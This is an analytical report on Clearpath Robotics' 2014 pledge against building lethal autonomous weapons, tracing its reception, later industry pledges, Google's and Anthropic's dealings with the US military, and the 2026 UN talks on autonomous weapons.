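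The Robotic Combat Vehicle, as planned, was not a lethal autonomous weapon either. The Army imagined it as a scout and escort for crewed vehicles, controlled by an operator in one of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). But the Army also hoped that better navigation and AI might let one operator control several vehicles, or let the vehicles work more autonomously. In May 2025 the Army changed its plans because of the programme's complexity and rising cost, as IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* reports, and by August it was pursuing a cheaper commercial vehicle.

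Whether Clearpath broke the 2022 pledge depends on what "support others to do so" means. The forum user took it to exclude any support for weaponization. Grammatically, however, "to do so" refers to arming the signatories' own robots and software. If an army tests navigation on an unarmed Warthog and then builds a different vehicle with a gun, the Warthog itself has not been armed. Selling a test platform is also several steps from building a weapon, because the seller does not design the weapon and the buyer could run the same experiment on another company's vehicle. That last defence is weak, since almost any supplier could use it.

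The objection is stronger against Gariepy's answer in Geneva. He had refused to write navigation software for an autonomous tank even if he did no work on its guns. Supplying the vehicle an army uses to develop navigation for its combat vehicles is different, because Clearpath does not write the software and the resulting vehicle may have a human gunner. But the two cases are similar enough that the distinction needs explaining. Clearpath does not appear to have answered the post publicly.

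### What the pledge cost

In the letter, Gariepy claimed that Clearpath had "more to lose than others might" because it sold robots to armed forces. The New Atlantis doubted this, because technology flows from civilian to military use and the announcement had brought free publicity. Gariepy admitted that the announcement had helped him recruit very good engineers who preferred to work with a clear conscience. He told Morley that the company had not expected so many applicants to take an interest in the issue, or so much public support.

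Clearpath grew from 56 employees in August 2014 to 70 by October, according to Robohub. It had about 80 the following April, and later in 2015 Morley put the number at 100, nearly 80% more than in August 2014.

But this growth does not show that the pledge cost Clearpath nothing, because nobody can know how much the company would have grown without it. Military customers who went elsewhere may not have said why, and contracts that were never offered would not appear in the company's accounts. Clearpath has not published its military revenue from before and after the pledge, or named any contract that it lost or refused.

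A better explanation for the hiring is that Clearpath was expanding into factories. In March 2015 it raised $14 million from investors to develop industrial machines, and it soon launched Otto, a line of self-driving vehicles that move materials around plants and warehouses, with General Electric as the first customer. Clearpath could therefore have grown even if the pledge lost it some military sales. The factory business would also have softened any such loss, so the pledge may have been easier to keep than it would have been for a firm that sold only to armies.

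The timing also made the pledge easier to make. In 2014 Clearpath gave up a market that hardly existed, and there is no public evidence that any customer had asked it for an autonomous weapon. A company loses more by refusing when a customer wants the product. When Scott interviewed Gariepy in 2026, the US Department of Defense was in a public dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Clearpath had made its pledge before there was anybody to fight with, and Gariepy did not think anyone in their right mind would pick a fight with the department without needing to.

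### After the sale to Rockwell

The American company Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, reportedly for about US$600 million. The price is little evidence of how the pledge affected Clearpath's business, because Rockwell sells equipment to factories and had an obvious use for Otto's vehicles whether or not the research side had turned away military work.

Rockwell appears to have neither adopted the pledge as its own policy nor renounced it. Clearpath's website still carries the press release *Clearpath Founder Signs Open Letter to UN for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (Bogdon, 2017), but leaving it online does not commit the new owner to it. A company profile from 2025 or later, published by the Robotics Council, describes "Clearpath Robotics by Rockwell Automation" as serving the military along with mining, agriculture, aerospace and universities. Clearpath made the pledge publicly,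 not in a contract, so Rockwell could probably drop it without telling anyone.

Gariepy stayed on and became Rockwell's vice-president of robotics. He also chairs the Canadian Robotics Council, and he spoke to Scott in April 2026 as an advocate for the industry. He welcomed Canada's new Defence Industrial Strategy, which identified robotics as a "sovereign capability", meaning one the country should be able to supply for itself. He argued that Canada's small military needed machines to multiply its strength because the country had a lot of territory, few people and a harsh climate, especially in the Arctic. He admired how Ukraine had rebuilt its economy around drones, and thought Canada could use its factories, natural resources and ties with Ukraine to prepare for the next conflict instead of the last one.

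Gariepy still supported the three military uses from the 2014 letter, and added training. His qualified support for weaponized robots is compatible with the original pledge but harder to reconcile with the spirit of the 2022 letter, although the companies had exempted states' existing technologies in that letter. When Scott asked where the line on lethal force should be, Gariepy said that people used the question for political advantage, and returned to accountability, certification and testing. He did not repeat the 2014 definition. Asked what kept him up at night, he said that Canada had a chance to build a more secure country and was not moving fast enough.

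## Reception, the claim to be first, and later pledges

### The reaction in 2014

The movement that Clearpath had just endorsed gave the pledge its warmest praise. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged other companies to follow, and its co-founder Mines Action Canada said Clearpath "has set the ethical standard for robotics companies around the world". ICRAC's *Canada’s leading robot company rejects ‘killer robots’* called it "unusual and bold" to put morality before profit, and suggested that the Canadian government now had more reason to act. Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014) presents the pledge as an addition to ICRAC's 2013 call for a ban.

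All three organisations belonged to the Campaign, so their judgements were not independent of one another. They also had a practical reason to welcome Clearpath. The company sold robots to armed forces, so opponents of a ban could not easily dismiss it as ignorant of the technology or hostile to the military.

AJung Moon, a researcher in human-robot interaction who wrote the Robohub article, saw the pledge as a precedent for corporate responsibility. She thought Clearpath had shown that robot makers could help write the ethical and legal rules for their products. She also expected the pledge to be good for business. She argued that dystopian fiction and the use of robots in war had made the public wary, and that as robots moved into homes and offices, people would more readily accept those from companies that were open about their ethics. She called this an intuition and offered no evidence.

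A HuffPost columnist also approved, but foresaw trouble defining autonomy. The columnist expected some robots to react too quickly for a person to evaluate and approve their actions, as anti-missile systems nearly do already. Lawyers and officials will argue over whether such machines are autonomous or merely fast. The columnist did not consider this a reason to abandon the principle.

VICE was the main sceptic. Its writer called the campaign a noble cause but thought the significance of Clearpath's decision was "potentially not much". Clearpath made small unmanned vehicles, whereas the large arms companies had powerful lobbyists and were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. The writer expected development to continue until firms like Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin or General Atomics signed up.

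VICE's argument is correct about supply, since Clearpath had never made weapons and its refusal took none off the market. The argument is less persuasive against the open letter's call for a ban, because a treaty would restrict arms companies in the states that joined it, whether or not those companies had made a pledge. Some of VICE's examples are also off the subject. Syrian rebels and US Army Rangers were using or about to use machine guns that a person fired by remote control, which Gariepy's definition allows.

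Other robot makers appear to have said nothing in public about the pledge between August and October 2014. In October Gariepy told the meeting at the UN that, judging from talks with "some of my professional colleagues", whom he did not name, Clearpath would not be the last company to make the commitment. Samsung and iRobot, the two manufacturers that Moon had compared with Clearpath, do not seem to have responded either. A company might stay quiet to avoid offending a customer or because nobody had asked it, so their silence is not evidence of what they thought of the pledge.

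### Was Clearpath the first?

Supporters and journalists credited Clearpath with several different firsts. The headline that Hennessey took from Business Insider called it the first robotics company to pledge not to make killer robots. At the UN, Gariepy dropped the word "robotics" and said, "We're the first company to do so." VICE called Clearpath the first robot manufacturer to join the Campaign, while Fast Company, in the article that Robohub reposted, called it the first company to join the movement for a treaty. The Campaign wrote more cautiously that Clearpath "is believed to be" the first company to make such a declaration, and Human Rights Watch hedged in the same way.

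It is fairly easy to check whether Clearpath was the first company to support the Campaign, because the Campaign knew who its supporters were. It is much harder to establish that Clearpath was the first to make the pledge, because that requires ruling out an earlier promise by any company anywhere. Nobody who made the claim described searching for one. Later repetitions add no evidence. Communitech stated without qualification that Clearpath was the first robotics company in the world to make the pledge, while Morley wrote in 2015 only that Gariepy was "perhaps" the first high-tech entrepreneur to build the position into his business plan.

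The most serious rival to Clearpath's claim to be first is DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in early 2014, some months before Clearpath's announcement. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis obtained a pledge from Google that nobody would ever use the company's AI for military or weapons purposes. A report from the time of the sale, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*, cites The Information for the news that Google was setting up an ethics board as part of the deal. In the Fast Company article about Clearpath, ICRAC's vice-chair, Peter Asaro, treated the board as a sign that companies like Google were thinking about the ethics of AI in general, according to an excerpt posted by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre.

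If TIME's account is right, DeepMind's condition was earlier than Clearpath's pledge and also broader, since it would have ruled out the logistics and reconnaissance work that Clearpath went on selling. But it was an understanding between a buyer and a seller. Outsiders had not seen it and could not hold Google to it, and it included no request to other companies or governments. Clearpath published its pledge, so anyone could check the company's conduct against it. DeepMind was also not a robotics company, so its condition does not contradict Business Insider's version of the claim.

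Many companies may have refused all military work before 2014, which ruled out building autonomous weapons too. Such a refusal is not a position on autonomous weapons in particular, since a firm might turn down defence contracts to avoid the paperwork. Clearpath kept its military customers and refused to build one kind of weapon, a policy that other military suppliers could copy without giving up military work.

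Clearpath is therefore the first company known to have publicly promised not to build lethal autonomous weapons specifically. An earlier promise may yet be found, so the Campaign's "believed to be" is still the right wording.

### From the UN to the 2018 pledge

Gariepy spoke at a meeting at the UN in New York on 21 October 2014. Croatia sponsored the meeting and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch moderated it, according to CNAS's *UN Side Meeting in New York on Autonomous Weapons* (2014). The Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and Miriam Struyk of PAX also spoke. Clearpath Robotics reported that more than two dozen countries attended, including France, which held the presidency of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Poland, which was due to hold it next. Gariepy sat next to Christof Heyns, whose report had started Clearpath's interest in the subject.

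The audience asked Gariepy many of its questions because he knew the technology. He was surprised to learn afterwards that only a few of the discussions so far had included anyone with technical knowledge. Many attendees told him they had never seen a private company take part so early and at such a level. Gariepy concluded that "we've definitely made an impact".

The company's own account supports a more modest claim, that the pledge gave Gariepy a platform and that he used it to tell diplomats things they had seldom heard from an engineer. States agreed to continue their talks and met again in Geneva the following April. But Gariepy had noted in October that most already seemed to want to continue, and that only a few had called for a ban. No source credits him with changing a government's position.

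In 2015 he was among more than 1,000 people who signed a statement from the AI research community calling for a ban. The most prominent signatories were the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Clearpath also became a member of the Campaign.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed an open letter to the UN. Gariepy was the first to sign, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017). Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, released the letter at a research conference in Melbourne. The founders warned that lethal autonomous weapons could bring a "third revolution in warfare", with fighting on a larger scale than ever and too fast for humans to comprehend. They also warned that despots and terrorists could turn the weapons on civilians, and that hackers could take them over.

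Clearpath described this as the first official joint stance by AI and robotics companies. That overstates it a little, because the signatories were founders, whose signatures do not necessarily bind their companies. Suleyman, for example, worked for a Google subsidiary and could not set Google's policy. The founders were also asking the UN to act, whereas Clearpath's 2014 pledge concerned its own conduct.

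In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a joint pledge of this kind. According to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals from 90 countries signed it. The 150 include University College London and the Swedish AI Society, which are not companies. Clearpath, its sister company Otto and Google DeepMind all signed.

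The signatories pledged not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else in doing so. This went well beyond Clearpath's 2014 press release, which had promised only not to manufacture them. By signing, Clearpath also committed itself not to write navigation software for somebody else's autonomous tank, which Gariepy had said in Geneva he would refuse to do. The text also includes an objection, missing from Gariepy's letter, to machines taking lives when "others – or nobody – will be culpable". This is close to the worry about responsibility that he later put first.

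Like the earlier promise, the 2018 pledge had no inspector and no penalty. It also did not define "support", so a company and its critics could still disagree about whether selling a test vehicle to an army counts.

There is little evidence that Clearpath started a movement, although the sequence of pledges makes it look that way. Gariepy's signatures show that he took part, but being first on the 2017 letter does not show that the other 115 founders signed because of him. Other manufacturers came closest to acknowledging an earlier example in the 2022 letter against arming general-purpose robots. In it, Boston Dynamics and its co-signatories refer to "those of us who have spoken on this issue in the past", but they do not say that anyone's example persuaded them.

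### The survey of 2019

PAX surveyed 50 companies from 12 countries to find out how far the technology industry had taken up such commitments, and summarised the survey in *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*. The companies worked on AI software, pattern recognition, swarming drones, ground robots and related technology. PAX sent each one a questionnaire and supplemented the answers with published material, according to *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019).

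The researchers asked three things about each company: whether it was developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to the weapons. They rated a company "best practice" if it had clearly made that commitment, and "high concern" if it had the technology and the military projects but had made no commitment.

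| PAX's rating | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 7 | Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs |
| Medium concern | 22 | Apple, Facebook, IBM |
| High concern | 21 | Amazon, Intel, Microsoft |

Five years after Clearpath's announcement, only 14% of these companies had made a clear commitment. PAX chose the companies for their relevance rather than at random, so the figure does not apply to the industry as a whole. A rating of high concern does not mean that a company was building autonomous weapons. Several of the firms, including Palantir and the drone maker Anduril, had not replied to PAX's requests to define their position. The survey measured what companies were willing to promise, so it is a suitable test of Gariepy's hope that others would follow, but a poor guide to what they would do under pressure.

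Clearpath had no visible influence on Google's place at the top. In April 2018, thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Klare attributes the change to the staff.

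### Google's reversal

In February 2025 Google removed that section of its principles. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) describes the deleted text as a ban on military use, but the wording PAX quotes was narrower and concerned weapons and other means of injuring people. Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any use would have to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This test lets the company decide case by case, as Gariepy preferred to do with his hard cases, whereas the old principle excluded some uses outright.

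DeepMind's private condition had also ended. TIME reported in 2025 that Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to militaries. The public principle had lasted less than seven years, and the private condition not much more than ten. Publicity did not stop Google from dropping the principle, but it let outsiders notice the change and ask Hassabis to explain it.

DeepMind's signature on the 2018 pledge became contentious in 2026. Google agreed that spring to let the US military use its Gemini models for classified work. In Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former research scientist at the company says the contract contains no restrictions against killer robots. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), relaying a Kyodo report of 29 April, says the agreement does exclude fully autonomous weapons, as well as the mass surveillance of Americans. The same report notes that the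 details are not public. Turner campaigned against the deal and resigned over it, and Sina's version is second-hand, so neither account settles the contract's terms. Even if Turner is right, that would not prove that anyone had used Gemini to build such a weapon.

Turner had tried to use the 2018 pledge to put pressure on Google from inside. About 250 employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the pledge as an individual. Dean publicly supported Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, but Turner does not believe Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal, though Turner could not see everything Dean did in private. Other staff left later in the year. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in protest at DeepMind's current military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle,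 2026).

### A refusal with a customer waiting

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is a recent case of a company refusing to support autonomous weapons. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

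Anthropic went to court twice because the department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

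Like Clearpath, Anthropic was willing to work for the military and objected only to particular uses. But Anthropic had to state its objection as a limit on what customers could do, because its general AI model could end up in a weapon that someone else built. Clearpath made vehicles, so it could keep its promise by not building a weapon, and its standard sales terms never gave it a say in what customers did.

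OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the department's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, and said that the agreement protected the same two limits. Turner reports that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. By 1 May the department had announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The department could therefore turn to other suppliers when one refused, much as VICE had predicted in Clearpath's case in 2014.

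### The UN talks in 2026

A treaty would address that problem by setting the same rule for every supplier in the states that joined. Twelve years after Clearpath called for one, states had not decided whether to make binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. This went further than the 2014 discussions, which did not aim to produce an agreed text. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding agreement and a start to negotiations by the end of 2026.

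About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and did not settle whether any future rules would be legally binding.

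The Swiss chair of the talks, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for a divided world. The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Some observers and former military officials suggested that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Willing states could then agree on a treaty without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia or any other country that stayed out.
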